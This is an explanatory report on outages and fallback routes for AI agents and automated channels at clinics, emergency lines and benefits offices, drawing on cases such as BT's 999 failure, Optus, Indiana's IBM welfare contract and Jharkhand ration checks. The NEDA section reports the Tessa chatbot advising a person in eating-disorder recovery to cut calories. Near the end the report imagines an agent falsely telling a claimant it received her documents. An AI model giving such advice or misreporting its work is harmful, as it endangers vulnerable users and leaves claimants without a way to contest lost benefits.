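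A clinic can't follow Amazon's example completely, because its patients need another route when the agent fails. But the clinic can use that route every day. If the example office sent five of its 100 hourly calls straight to staff, the staff would take about three more calls an hour, or 18 minutes of work. This would keep them in practice, and the office would soon notice if the route broke.

### A helpline that closed before its replacement had proved itself

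The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) ran a helpline for more than 20 years. Nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022, according to WAER's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* (2023). The helpline had five or six paid staff, two supervisors and 90 to 165 volunteers.

Contacts to NEDA's helpline had more than doubled since before the pandemic. Many came from people who were suicidal or facing abuse, and the volunteers had no crisis training. NEDA couldn't respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for a reply to a message. On 31 March 2023, NEDA told staff that it would wind down the helpline and move to a chatbot called Tessa. Four days earlier, the staff had formally notified NEDA that they had unionised. NEDA denied that the two were connected and cited demand, legal liability and insurance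 costs.

Tessa was a poor substitute for a helpline. Its designers built it to take people through a several-week course on body image, using prewritten replies. In a small study, college students who used it became less worried about their weight and shape than a control group. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who led the team, said it wasn't meant to offer a listening ear as the helpline had.

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) closed its helpline in May 2023. Late that month Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the field who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa, the chatbot NEDA was promoting. It advised her to cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving her screenshots. Cass, which operated the chatbot, had added a feature that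 generated new answers. Cass said the contract covered the change, while NEDA said nobody had told it. In June NEDA said that closing the helpline and promoting Tessa had been separate decisions.

NEDA was right to withdraw the chatbot quickly, but it no longer had a helpline to send people to. One volunteer asked at the time why NEDA couldn't have both the chatbot and the helpline. An operator needs a fallback for an agent that keeps running but gives harmful advice as much as for one that crashes. It should keep the old service open until the new one has been shown to work with real users, because a trained team of volunteers is hard to reassemble.

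NEDA's *Get Help* page now refers people who want to talk to someone to helplines run by other organisations. The two general helplines it lists are open only from Monday to Friday, but people in crisis can contact the 988 lifeline at any time. Nobody has published figures on how many users of NEDA's former helpline found help elsewhere.

### Drills that test the whole route

ONC recommends an unannounced downtime drill at least once a year. Engineers argue in slides from USENIX (2020), a computing association, that without a recovery exercise, an organisation has no grounds for confidence in its plan.

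The best measurements come from *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, in which four Swiss hospital pharmacies each ran two exercises at least four months apart. Staff completed 69% of the expected actions in the first exercise and 84% in the second, and the time needed to gather a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to five. The exercises simulated a road accident and a terrorist attack rather than a computer failure, and the study had no comparison group. Still, three of the four pharmacies had no disaster plan until the first exercise prompted them to write one.

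Preparing for a drill can be as useful as running it. *Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals* describes a German university hospital that spent eight months checking which of its processes depended on computers and creating paper alternatives before it simulated 72 hours without IT. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* describes an exercise in which seven simulated patients went through a whole outpatient visit, from registration to payment. Following patients through the whole visit can expose a failed handover between departments that each work well alone.

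An office could test how it copes without its AI agent by switching the agent off for half an hour on a quiet afternoon, without warning the phone team. Colleagues would ring in as test callers, including one with an urgent symptom, one who speaks little English and one with a withheld number. The office would record how long each waited and whether they got what they needed. In the staffing example, a half-hour drill would leave a queue of 20 people, which would take an hour to clear. Once that drill went smoothly, the office could try a busier hour, and then take the records offline as well. A crisis line shouldn't experiment on real callers, so it would need a separate test number.

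### Do idle staff cancel the savings?

A manager could fairly object that the office bought the agent to save money and now has to pay staff to stand by in case it fails. If Anthropic's API kept failing at the rate it did in the 90 days to 4 September 2026, and failures came at random times, an office open 40 hours a week would lose the agent for about two and a half working hours a quarter. Keeping six staff instead of four would add about 1,000 paid hours over the same period. If the two extra staff did nothing else, the expense would be hard to defend, especially for an office that can also switch to a second AI supplier.

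Staff can do other work between calls, as long as they can drop it at once. They could check the agent's bookings against the calendar, phone past callers to ask whether they got help, or process paper claims. The office still saves money. Without the agent, it would need at least ten staff to take 100 calls an hour, so keeping six saves four of the six posts it could cut. The two extra staff would also help when colleagues are ill or the agent starts giving bad advice.

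Another option is to have a person handle every call with help from AI. NHS 24, which runs Scotland's 111 health line, does this for about two million calls a year, according to IT Pro's *Upgrading mission-critical services with AI, without causing disruption* (2026). If the software fails, the caller is still talking to a person. This option gives up much of the saving in staff, so it suits urgent health calls better than questions about opening hours.

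An office can work out how many staff it needs from the longest wait it is willing to accept. In a three-hour outage, the longest wait is two hours with six staff, 45 minutes with eight and 20 minutes with nine. The extra staff can do other work between outages. Two trained colleagues from another department, who take a few calls each week to stay in practice, could raise the number from six to eight within minutes.

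## What happened when emergency and health lines failed?

Emergency and health lines have failed for hours, even at organisations that had backups. AI caused none of the failures described here, but they are relevant to AI agents that control access to services because large numbers of people suddenly couldn't reach a service, and regulators and inquiries have since established much about why.

### BT's 999 service, June 2023

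BT's staff answer every 999 call in the UK and transfer the caller to the police, ambulance, fire service or coastguard. Early on 25 June 2023, their computers began restarting as calls arrived, and calls dropped during the transfer. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, attributed this to a configuration error in a server file in its announcement *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024). The error led to the first nationwide loss of 999 since the service began in 1937, according to the UK government's post-incident review, *Public Emergency Call Service disruption, Sunday 25 June 2023* (2024).

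| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 06:24 | Call handlers notice that calls are cutting off |
| 07:02 | BT opens an internal incident |
| 07:31 | BT tries to switch to its backup system and fails |
| 08:01 | BT emails the emergency services |
| 08:50 | The backup system takes all calls |
| 09:35 | BT makes its first public statement |
| About 15:45 | The government issues a statement to the media |
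| 16:56 | The main system handles all calls again |

The disruption lasted ten and a half hours, and for nearly 80 minutes nobody could get through. BT at first counted 11,470 failed calls. The government's review put the number of callers who couldn't reach the emergency services at 9,641, while Ofcom later counted nearly 14,000 failed attempts by 12,392 callers.

If Ofcom's count is complete, at most about 1,600 of those callers failed more than once. The other 87% or so got through on their second attempt, found another route or stopped trying, but Ofcom's figures don't show how many did each.

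BT ran the 999 emergency line on three clusters of equipment, each able to carry all the traffic, with a separate backup system behind them. When one cluster developed a fault, no alarm went off, according to BT Group's own review, so engineers couldn't tell which one was faulty and decided to abandon all three. The switch to the backup failed because the instructions were poor and the team didn't know the process well. Engineers then put one of the clusters back into service, but it was the faulty one, and the partial failure became total.

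The backup also couldn't handle the demand and, unlike the main system, didn't pass on callers' locations automatically, so control room staff had to ask people where they were. Deaf and speech-impaired people who use text relay, a service that converts between text and speech, couldn't make any calls, even to friends.

Some people heard that they should ring 101 for the police or 111 for medical help. That advice didn't apply in Northern Ireland, and the fire service and coastguard had no alternative number. The government considered alerting mobile phones but decided against it, partly because the failure was national and such alerts suit a specific area.

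The emergency services have not confirmed any case of serious harm. BT spent until Wednesday morning trying to ring back the callers it had identified. It passed the details of those it couldn't reach to the police, but never reached 253 people.

BT has since simplified the switching procedure, improved its monitoring and upgraded the backup. The emergency services, BT and the government agreed on a procedure for notifying one another and advising the public. Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million, after a 30% discount for admitting liability and settling.

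### Optus and Triple Zero, September 2025

Optus is Australia's second-largest telecoms company. Shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, its contractor Nokia began upgrading a firewall, a device that filters network traffic. This upgrade was the sixteenth of 18, and the first 15 had gone well. Before the upgrade, an engineer isolated the firewall without diverting its traffic. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls, but not calls to 000, the emergency number known as Triple Zero.

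The Optus triple zero outage lasted about 14 hours and affected South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. Of 605 emergency calls in that time, 455 failed to connect, according to AAP's *Mistakes, gaps during deadly Optus triple zero outage*.

Emergency calls had a backup in the other carriers' networks. A phone that can't use its own network should "camp on" to another one for an emergency call, but TelSoc, an Australian telecoms society, noted that this failed for many calls. A timer that controls how long an emergency call keeps trying to connect may have contributed. Optus had cut it from 600 seconds to 10 because some Google phones couldn't retry after a failed emergency call. Other carriers reportedly use between 150 and 600 seconds. Kerry Schott, who led an independent review for Optus, found that the timer setting was the only significant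 difference in how Optus's network and the others handled emergency calls. The change made for the Google phones may therefore have made the backup less reliable for other phones.

Optus and Nokia took 13 hours to understand the problem, although they had several chances to notice it sooner. Both companies' systems raised alerts during the upgrade, but engineers attributed them to the upgrade itself. Five people told an Optus call centre that their emergency calls weren't working, and the call centre didn't escalate their reports. Optus monitored Triple Zero calls only as a national total, which hid a regional failure. Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls, saw nothing wrong either. It told a parliamentary inquiry that its systems had worked as intended, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. They probably had, since Telstra would have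 no record of calls that never reached it.

Schott's review lists ten mistakes and blames "a lack of care about a critical service". Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on a blog about software failures, disputes that explanation. Nokia had chosen a procedure from 2022 that didn't include diverting the traffic, three reviewers had missed this, and the engineer then followed the procedure correctly. The engineer had doubts and isolated the firewall only as a precaution. The blog's objection is persuasive because a company that concludes its engineers were careless may discipline them and leave the faulty procedure in use.

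Optus has linked the outage to two deaths, and coroners are still investigating, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*.

Optus has since put the timer back to 600 seconds. In July 2026 Australia's telecoms regulator, ACMA, took the company to court, alleging 1,005 breaches of its emergency-call duties. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach, or about A$251 million in total (ACMA, 2026). The court has not yet ruled. Large fines evidently don't guarantee reliability, since Optus subsidiaries had already paid more than A$12 million in penalties over a November 2023 outage and another outage still blocked 46 emergency calls, as Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026) reported.

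### The 988 crisis line, December 2022

People in the United States can call 988 when they are suicidal or in mental distress. On 1 December 2022, less than five months after the number launched, its voice calls stopped working for nearly a day. SecurityWeek's *Feds Say Cyberattack Caused Suicide Helpline’s Outage* (2023) attributes the outage to an attack on the network of Intrado, the helpline's telecoms supplier.

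The outage probably blocked thousands of calls, but the number can only be estimated. The line answered nearly five million calls, chats and texts in its first year, or about 13,500 a day, according to the US telecoms regulator, the FCC (2023). That total includes more than phone calls, and demand in December may have been below the yearly average.

More than 200 crisis centres answer the line, so it could easily survive losing any one of them. But calls to all of them went through Intrado's network, which made that network a single point of failure. The same outage affected the Disaster Distress Helpline, another federal line that people in distress might have turned to.

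When the 988 phone line failed, people could still reach it by text or chat, and officials offered alternative phone numbers. The 988 line had these fallbacks ready in a way that 999 did not. They would have been less useful to somebody with only a landline, or to anyone too distressed to look for a second number. WHIO (2022), an Ohio broadcaster, reported that a health department spokeswoman announced at about 11:20 p.m. that people could call 988 again.

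The department called the disruption "unacceptable", but there is no known official finding that it harmed a particular caller. Such harm would be very hard to establish because a crisis line may not know who tried to call. In July 2023 the FCC began requiring phone companies to report outages that could affect 988, partly so that officials can tell the public sooner about other ways to get through.

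### The Rogers network, July 2022

Rogers, a Canadian phone and internet company, was upgrading the core of its network when staff removed a filter that limited how much routing data passed through. The data flooded the main routers and crashed them. Service failed at 4:58 a.m. on 8 July 2022 and returned gradually until 7 a.m. the next day, about 26 hours later. More than 12 million customers lost service, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for Canada's telecoms regulator. That figure doesn't show how many people tried and failed to reach a doctor.

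*What Health Care Organizations Have Learned From Telecommunication Outages* (Solomon, 2026) describes the effects on health services. Family clinics couldn't fax prescriptions, schedule appointments or see patients by video. Toronto's vaccination clinics lost access to the provincial booking and records system for COVID-19 vaccines, and care homes lost their residents' records. Remote areas suffered more because they often rely on the network to consult specialists.

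Rogers' management network ran on the core that had crashed, so its engineers struggled to talk to each other or investigate remotely, which delayed the repair by hours. Michael Garron Hospital in Toronto had no backup for its mobile phones, and some of its doctors were unreachable because they used Rogers too. Managers had to work out which staff the outage affected and find other ways to contact them.

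The hospital's information chief described the threat to patients as indirect, and Solomon reports no death attributed to the outage. The hospital later gave selected staff a second mobile subscription with another carrier on the same phone. This costs less than most measures in this field, and a clinic could set it up in an afternoon. Thirteen telecoms companies also agreed to help each other in major outages, including by carrying each other's calls.

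### Health services whose software stopped

A health line can fail even when its phones work. In August 2022, hackers attacked Advanced, which supplies software to the National Health Service, through a customer's account that lacked multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). The attack disrupted NHS 111, the line for urgent medical problems, and left staff in a dozen English health trusts unable to see patients' records, according to The Doctor's *ICO fines IT firm for data breach*.

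It is harder to establish how long the disruption to 111 lasted, or how many callers it delayed, than for the BT and Optus failures. The case went to the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, which had little reason to count calls. Its *Advanced Computer Software Group Limited* (2025) announces a fine of £3.07 million for security failings that put 79,404 people's personal information at risk. That figure leaves out people who were affected only by a longer wait for a nurse. Staff could still speak to patients without the records, so even a complete log of answered calls would have understated the damage.

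CrowdStrike's failure was much larger, but much shorter for most of those affected. On 19 July 2024 the security company released a faulty update that crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows computers. The outage affected 911 connections in some areas, as well as hospitals, airlines and government offices.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, monitored signals from US hospitals' internet addresses and recorded which services went down. They found disruptions to nearly 1,100 separate services at addresses belonging to 759 hospitals. They could tie about 450 of these services to clinical work. The other 631 (58.5%) had no clinical role or one that the researchers couldn't identify.

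This method doesn't rely on hospitals to report their own failures, and it works on the day of the outage. But it can miss internal systems that aren't visible from the internet. It also can't show whether an outage harmed patients, because a hospital that moved smoothly to paper would look the same from outside as one in chaos.

University Health Network in Toronto appears to have been closer to the first kind. Staff arrived to blue error screens and switched to manual records. They rescheduled several non-urgent appointments, and all critical clinical systems were running again by the end of the day. The network's technology chief credits a policy of pausing software updates, which limited how many machines received the faulty update.

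### Did anyone die because of these failures?

Two deaths are linked to the Optus outage, but nobody has yet shown that the outage caused them. An outage caused a death only if the person would probably have lived had the call gone through. To judge that, a coroner has to work out what was wrong with the person, whether someone else reached an ambulance and how soon one could have arrived. Early reports linked the outage to four deaths, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*, but Optus later put the number at two.

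Some people who need an ambulance die however quickly it comes. Suppose, for illustration, that one emergency call in 200 is about such a person. Among 455 failed calls, there would then be about two such deaths even if the outage had made no difference to anyone's survival. So if two people died, we can't tell from the total alone whether the outage had no effect or whether both could have been saved.

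Statistics wouldn't help much with so few calls. If the outage had doubled the death rate, the expected number of deaths would have risen from about two to between four and five, a total that could easily occur by chance. Only an investigation of each death can establish whether the outage contributed to it.

The same reasoning applies to the "no confirmed reports" of serious harm in the BT case. At one in 200, about 60 of BT's 12,392 callers would have been ringing about someone who was going to die anyway. The phrase means only that the emergency services haven't tied any serious harm to the failure, so some people who failed to get through may still have been harmed. Investigators are also much more likely to examine a death than the case of a stroke patient who reached hospital an hour late and lost the use of an arm.

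There is strong evidence that these failures cut off access on a large scale and for hours. Evidence on whether they caused injury or death is thin, partly because outages destroy some of the records needed to tell. Ofcom fined BT without waiting for proof of harm, because the potential harm was "extremely significant". Judging by potential harm seems right for a service whose callers may need help within minutes.

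### What carries over to an AI front door

BT's call handlers noticed the fault almost at once because they were on the line when calls dropped, and they told the network team within 16 minutes. A clinic that replaces its receptionists with an agent loses the staff who could notice a fault this way. It may also lose the staff who would hear complaints. The five Optus customers who reported the fault reached staff, who didn't pass it on, but if a clinic's agent answers every call, patients can't call a person to report a problem with the agent.

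Averages can hide an AI failure, as they hid the Optus failure. If an agent company serves 200 clinics of equal size and every call to one of them fails, the company's overall success rate falls by half a percentage point, which could easily be mistaken for normal daily variation. Separate alarms for each clinic would detect the failure, and so would a clinic manager who called the clinic's number from a mobile phone every morning.

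Urgent calls may follow a path that nobody checks. In the Optus failure, ordinary calls were rerouted automatically, so testing with an ordinary call would not have revealed the fault. Similarly, a clinic's agent might handle bookings normally while its transfer to the duty nurse is broken. A test call about opening hours won't detect that, so at least some test calls should report an urgent symptom such as chest pain.

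These backups failed for mundane reasons. BT's team didn't know the procedure, and Rogers's repair network needed the equipment it was supposed to repair. An agent company could repeat the Rogers mistake by running its control panel on the same cloud as its agent. A clinic that relies on its phone carrier to divert calls should check that the carrier's website doesn't also depend on that cloud.

People who can't get through also need to know right away where else to go. BT's first statement came more than three hours after the fault began. A clinic's recorded outage message should include a second number, and its carrier should be able to play the message whenever the agent fails. The clinic should also keep a list of incoming numbers outside the agent's software so that staff can call people back, as BT did. BT failed to reach only 253 of the 9,641 callers in the government's count, or fewer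 than 3%.

These failures differ in other ways from an outage of AI agents at a clinic or benefits office. Most calls to those places aren't emergencies, so an hour's outage there will usually do far less harm than an hour without 999. A single clinic's failure is also local, although an outage at a large model supplier could stop many agents at once. Clinics can test their lines freely, whereas Australian rules ask carriers to keep non-genuine emergency calls to a minimum.

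A silent AI failure could be worse in one respect, because the patient would have no reason to try anything else. People who rang 999 during the total outage knew they hadn't got through, and could try a neighbour, a hospital or another number. After a silent failure, the patient's call also wouldn't be counted as failed, because it connected.

### Has an AI agent's outage blocked anyone's care?

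There is no known documented case of an AI agent's outage stopping someone from getting care. Solomon's February 2026 article on what health organisations have learned from outages doesn't include one. The closest case is NEDA's eating disorders helpline, but NEDA took down the chatbot that replaced it because of the advice the chatbot gave, and the helpline had already closed by then.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because most AI front doors are new and few yet handle a whole request without staff. Investigators could count the callers in BT's failure because the law required BT to report it to Ofcom. But when a clinic's agent fails for a morning, the only record may be in the supplier's logs, and a patient who couldn't get through may assume the line was busy, as it often was before.

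## What happened when benefits depended on one automated channel?

A failed call to 999 can cause harm within minutes, but when a call to a benefits office fails, the harm usually comes weeks later, if the office closes the caller's case because she missed a deadline. That can leave her without money or food for months. This harm is easier to measure than that of an emergency outage, because benefits offices record whom they pay. Economists have used those records to count the people who went without benefits when an office became harder to reach, though none of the systems they studied was a modern AI agent.

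### How a missed call becomes a lost benefit

The main food benefit in the United States is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps. An applicant fills in a form, sends proof of her identity and income, and usually has an interview. If the office approves her, she must renew at regular intervals, with more documents and sometimes another interview. If she misses a step, the office can refuse or end her benefits without deciding whether she qualifies.

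In 2018 and 2019, Los Angeles approved 43.5% of SNAP applications, refused 33.7% because the applicant had missed the interview, and refused only 6.5% because the applicant was ineligible, according to NBER's *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption*. Missed interviews accounted for about 60% of refusals. Homonoff, Lee and Meckel (2025) cite earlier research in which the share was up to half. Some of those applicants may have found work and lost interest in the application, so these figures don't show how many eligible people missed out on benefits.

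Better evidence comes from SNAP renewals in San Francisco. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) compared households whose renewal interviews fell at different times of the month. Those with later interviews had less time to rearrange a missed one and were 22% less likely to renew. The date would have made no difference if the office had closed only the cases of people who no longer qualified. Households that lost SNAP because of a late date were as needy as the average recipient, and they lost an average of $600 in benefits over the following year. Most soon got back on, but a quarter stayed off for more than a year.

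Suppose a household has to renew by the last working day of the month, and the office's phone line is down for all eight hours of that day. The line could still have 99.9% availability for the year, because eight hours is less than 0.1% of it. If the household then went a year without SNAP, the loss of benefits would last more than a thousand times as long as the outage. The same outage on the 3rd of the month might not harm the household, because it could call again the next day. To measure the damage from an outage, a benefits office should count the callers who had a deadline that week.

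### Indiana replaces its caseworkers

In December 2006, Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help run its welfare system. The governor's office promised better service and nearly $500 million in administrative savings over the ten years (Gov. Mitch Daniels' Newsroom, 2006). State employees would still make every final decision on who qualified.

Until then, each family had a local caseworker who guided it through the process in person. Under the new system, people applied online or through a call centre, and about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes how software put each task in a queue, so applicants spoke to a different operator every time they called. The call centres soon left tens of thousands of calls unanswered.

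People also had to send in documents that the state already held on paper, because IBM wanted every record in electronic form. About 11,000 documents were waiting to be processed in December 2007, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 were lost. A single missing document could lead to a refusal, and the refusal letters didn't say what the mistake was. One woman missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She rang the call centre to explain but lost her benefits anyway, according to the state's later lawsuit against IBM.

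In the summer of 2008, federal officials advised Indiana to delay further expansion because people were waiting too long for benefits. Mitchell Roob, who ran the state agency, replied that waiting times were still within the federal limit (Government Technology, 2008). This was weak reassurance because call centre workers sometimes recommended premature refusals to shorten waiting times, according to Wu and Meyer, who cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*. Indiana ended the contract in December 2009 and moved decisions back to local offices, where people could again see a caseworker.

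### How many people lost benefits in Indiana?

IBM's system reached 12 counties in October 2007, another 27 in March 2008 and 20 more in May 2008. The state then stopped the expansion, leaving 33 of its 92 counties with the old system. This let Wu and Meyer compare the two groups using a method called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change in the automated counties − change in the other counties

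For example, if enrolment fell 10% in the automated counties while it rose 5% in the others, the estimated effect would be a fall of roughly 15%. The comparison matters because the rollout overlapped with a deep recession, when more people everywhere needed help. Enrolment barely fell in some automated counties, but it would probably have risen without IBM's system.

The method works only if the two groups of counties would have followed the same trend without the rollout. Wu and Meyer left out the two most populous counties because they were too different from the rest. In the remaining counties, SNAP enrolment had moved in parallel for 18 years before the rollout, and unemployment continued to move in parallel afterwards. The results were similar when they added counties just across the state border to the comparison.

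| Programme | How often people renew | Effect on enrolment after one year | Effect four years after IBM's system ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash aid for poor families (TANF) | Every 6 months | 24% lower | None |
| Food benefits (SNAP) | Every 6 to 12 months | 15% lower | 3% lower, possibly by chance |
| Health cover (Medicaid) | Usually every 12 months | 4% lower | 2% lower |

The Medicaid estimates are the least certain. Neighbouring counties switched at the same time, and after accounting for this, Wu and Meyer could no longer rule out chance.

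Losses were larger in programmes that made people renew more often. Every renewal is another chance for an unanswered call or a lost document to end a benefit. But families on cash aid are also poorer on average, so they might have found the new system harder to use. To test this, Wu and Meyer looked at people who were receiving all three benefits just before the rollout. Over three years, the system reduced this group's enrolment in cash aid by 11.5% and in SNAP by 4.2%, but had almost no effect on its Medicaid enrolment. Since these were the same people, the differences must come mostly from the programmes.

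People who lost existing benefits were worse off than those who normally leave. Those leaving SNAP in the automated counties had incomes about 8% lower, and disability rates about 5% higher, than expected from the comparison with other counties. Among new applicants, by contrast, the system mostly kept out people who were better off. That makes sense if people with modest needs give up on a difficult application, while people with serious needs apply anyway and then struggle to renew. Enrolment in SNAP and cash aid also fell further in counties with more poverty.

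### Was it the phones or the paperwork?

Wu and Meyer can't tell how much of the fall came from unanswered calls, because the call centres, the document rules and the lower tolerance for mistakes all began at the same time. Some of the people who lost benefits were probably ineligible. The share of SNAP cases that were overpaid fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, and reducing fraud was one of the state's aims.

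The cash aid figures suggest that paperwork mattered a good deal. Some cases cover only children, usually because the children live with a relative, and involve little or no proof of income. Over three years, enrolment fell by about 15% in these cases and by about 21% in cases that included an adult. The rise in people leaving the programme came entirely from the cases with an adult. But those adults had to report every change in their income, which meant contacting the office more often, so the effects of the phones and the paperwork can't be fully separated even here.

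The 15% fall in SNAP is therefore an estimate of the effect of the whole package, not of overloaded phone lines alone. It may also leave out some losses. Enrolment in Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit that IBM didn't handle, fell by 2% to 3% in the automated counties. Wu and Meyer suggest that people may have missed out because they no longer had a caseworker to tell them about it.

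### Fingerprints for food rations in Jharkhand

India's Public Distribution System provides subsidised grain to about 800 million people through local dealers. In the state of Jharkhand, the government began requiring people to prove their identity biometrically, typically with a fingerprint, before collecting their rations. The scanner checked each person against Aadhaar, the national identity database. The government wanted to reduce leakage, the gap between the grain dealers receive and the grain households get.

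*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports a large randomised experiment on the change. The experiment covered 132 blocks (subdivisions of a district), 87 of which got the fingerprint requirement before the rest. A survey in early 2017 compared the two groups.

The fingerprint requirement did not reduce leakage, which was about 20% in the blocks that didn't yet have it. It did shut some people out and made collecting rations more costly, especially for vulnerable groups. The check could catch little fraud, because at most 3% of ration cards were fake. More often, dealers kept part of a real customer's ration, which a fingerprint check can't prevent.

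In July 2017, the state began using the digital records to decide how much grain to send each dealer. If the records showed that a dealer had grain left over, the state deducted it from the next delivery. It also deducted grain recorded as left over from earlier months, although many dealers had already disposed of it. In the first month, an extra 1.6 million people, or 13% of beneficiaries in the blocks that had started first, got no rations. The state suspended the policy within four months.

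Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that the reforms as a whole reduced corruption, but that 1.5 million to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published in Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors dispute that the reforms reduced corruption. They point out that leakage fell only after July 2017, that this finding came from a before-and-after comparison rather than the randomised experiment, and that the fall had mostly faded within three months. They describe it as a recovery of grain that had leaked earlier. The two teams agree about the fingerprint requirement itself, and Drèze's own survey of 890 households had reached the same result. His objection seems right for anyone deciding whether to introduce such a check, since the check alone did not reduce leakage.

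The causes of lost benefits are easier to separate in Jharkhand than in Indiana. The fingerprint requirement changed how people proved who they were but not who was entitled to food, so the losses it caused in the experiment were almost entirely losses of access. The much larger losses of July 2017 came mainly from the decision to withhold grain. The state also cancelled at least 300,000 ration cards, by its own figures, that people hadn't linked to Aadhaar, and called them fake. Most belonged to real households, which tended to be poorer and less educated than others.

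The July rule also removed an informal fallback. Before then, if the scanner rejected a widow's worn fingerprints, a sympathetic dealer could give her the rice anyway at no cost to himself. Under the rule, the state deducted unrecorded grain from his next delivery, so he would have had to cover the cost of her rice.

### When Social Security offices closed

The clearest evidence on the effect of access alone comes from the US Social Security Administration, which closed 118 local offices from 2000 onwards. These offices help people apply for disability benefits, but state agencies make the medical decisions. A closure therefore took away a place to get help without changing the medical criteria or the people who assessed claims against them.

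Deshpande and Li's *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019) compared areas whose nearest office had just closed with areas whose nearest office would close more than two years later. The agency might have been closing offices where demand was already falling, so the comparison relied on the timing of closures, which appeared to be random even though the choice of offices wasn't.

After a local office closed, disability applications in the area fell by 10% and the number of people who ended up with benefits fell by 16%. Both effects lasted for at least two years. In an average zip code, there were 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards every three months. If the closures didn't affect decisions on the remaining claims, about four in five of the missing applications would have succeeded. That assumption may not hold, because local offices also collect medical records, and some of the fall in awards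 may come from people who applied with weaker evidence.

| How the claim would usually end | Fall in applications |
|---|---|
| Refused, including after any appeal | 5% |
| Refused at first, then approved on appeal | 34% |
| Approved at once, with some chance of recovery | 17% |
| Approved at once, with no recovery expected | 3% |

Applications fell most among people who qualified but whose claims were hard to prove. They probably had the most to gain from someone who could help with the forms. The most severely disabled people kept applying, perhaps because hospitals or relatives helped them. Applications fell by 14% among people who hadn't finished high school and by 5% among college graduates.

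Deshpande and Li attribute only 4% of the fall in applications to the longer journey, which added about ten minutes of driving. They attribute 54% to congestion at the remaining offices and 42% to other burdens of switching offices. Visitors to the remaining offices waited almost five minutes longer, and claims took three more days to process. Congestion affects people who phone their local office as well as those who visit. It also harmed people in neighbouring areas, whose own offices had stayed open. Applications there fell by 4.6% and the number of new recipients by 9.3%.

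Online applications made up for only a small part of the loss. They rose by 14% after a closure, but only about 7% of applicants had been applying online, and applications in person or by phone fell by nearly a fifth. At the time, people could apply online for only one of the two disability programmes. Digital access also "assumes a working phone, internet, data, language access, digital literacy, and time", as Scott (2026) wrote of Connecticut's benefits system in *The automated gatekeepers of CT’s safety net*.

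Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society $1.2 billion more than they saved. They use the government's own medical standard for who deserves support. If only the most severe disabilities counted, the closures would be a net benefit. Few people would defend so strict a standard, but because the dollar figure depends on this choice, it is less solid than the fall in applications.

### Letting people choose when to call

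Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues (2024), in *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, tested whether making contact easier raises enrolment among 65,000 SNAP applicants in Los Angeles. The office normally scheduled the interviews, but the experiment let some applicants phone for theirs when it suited them.

The option raised food benefit approvals by six percentage points among people offered it and doubled the number of early approvals. Applicants still had to have an interview and meet the same income limits, so the whole gain came from easier access. The results of a similar trial in Boulder, Colorado, closely matched these, according to Moynihan's *Making SNAP Interviews More Flexible Increases Take-up*.

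Flexible interviews left much of the problem unsolved. Los Angeles was refusing about a third of applications over missed interviews, so even if all the extra approvals came from that group, the option prevented fewer than one in five of those refusals. Giannella and colleagues found that the effect also shrank over time, to a little over two percentage points in long-term participation. This suggests that many of the extra recipients would have got benefits on a later attempt or needed them only briefly.

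An office can also require less paperwork. California stopped requiring SNAP recipients to file a report every quarter, and Unrath found that more of them stayed enrolled. The requirement had mostly deterred people with higher earnings, as its supporters would want. Unrath still concludes that dropping it was worthwhile, because processing the reports cost more than the better targeting saved. A check can be worth keeping, but only if its benefits outweigh both the cost of running it and the harm to eligible people it turns away.

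### Would an AI agent do better?

Indiana's call centres couldn't answer everyone, and Social Security's remaining offices became congested. An AI agent would probably reduce such delays, because it can take hundreds of calls at once, at any hour. If it could also carry out the interview, it would offer much the same flexibility as the Los Angeles experiment. But if only staff may do interviews, callers would still have to wait for staff after the agent answered. Missouri's food-benefit callers had trouble getting through to staff for interviews, and in 2024 a federal court ruled against the state.

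Indiana promised, as governments often do, that a person would make the final decision, but the failures came earlier, in the calls and paperwork that the state had handed to IBM. Having a person decide protects people from a bad decision by the software, but it doesn't help someone whose call never connects or whose documents disappear. An office that uses an AI agent should check what happens to people before their case reaches a decision-maker.

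Staff also need to be able to help when the agent can't. A receptionist who can see that a caller is genuine may want to book the interview by hand, just as the ration dealer handed over the rice. But if her manager judges her on how few calls she takes over from the agent, she has the same reason to refuse that the dealer had after July 2017.

An office can prevent much of the harm from an outage by moving its deadlines. If the agent fails on the last day of the month, the office could give everyone with a renewal due that week another ten days. This costs little, because most of them would have renewed anyway. But the office can extend deadlines only if it knows about the failure. If the agent tells a claimant that it has received her documents when it hasn't, nobody will extend her deadline. The agent should therefore give each claimant a reference number and a written record of what it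 has done, which she can use to challenge the closure of her case.

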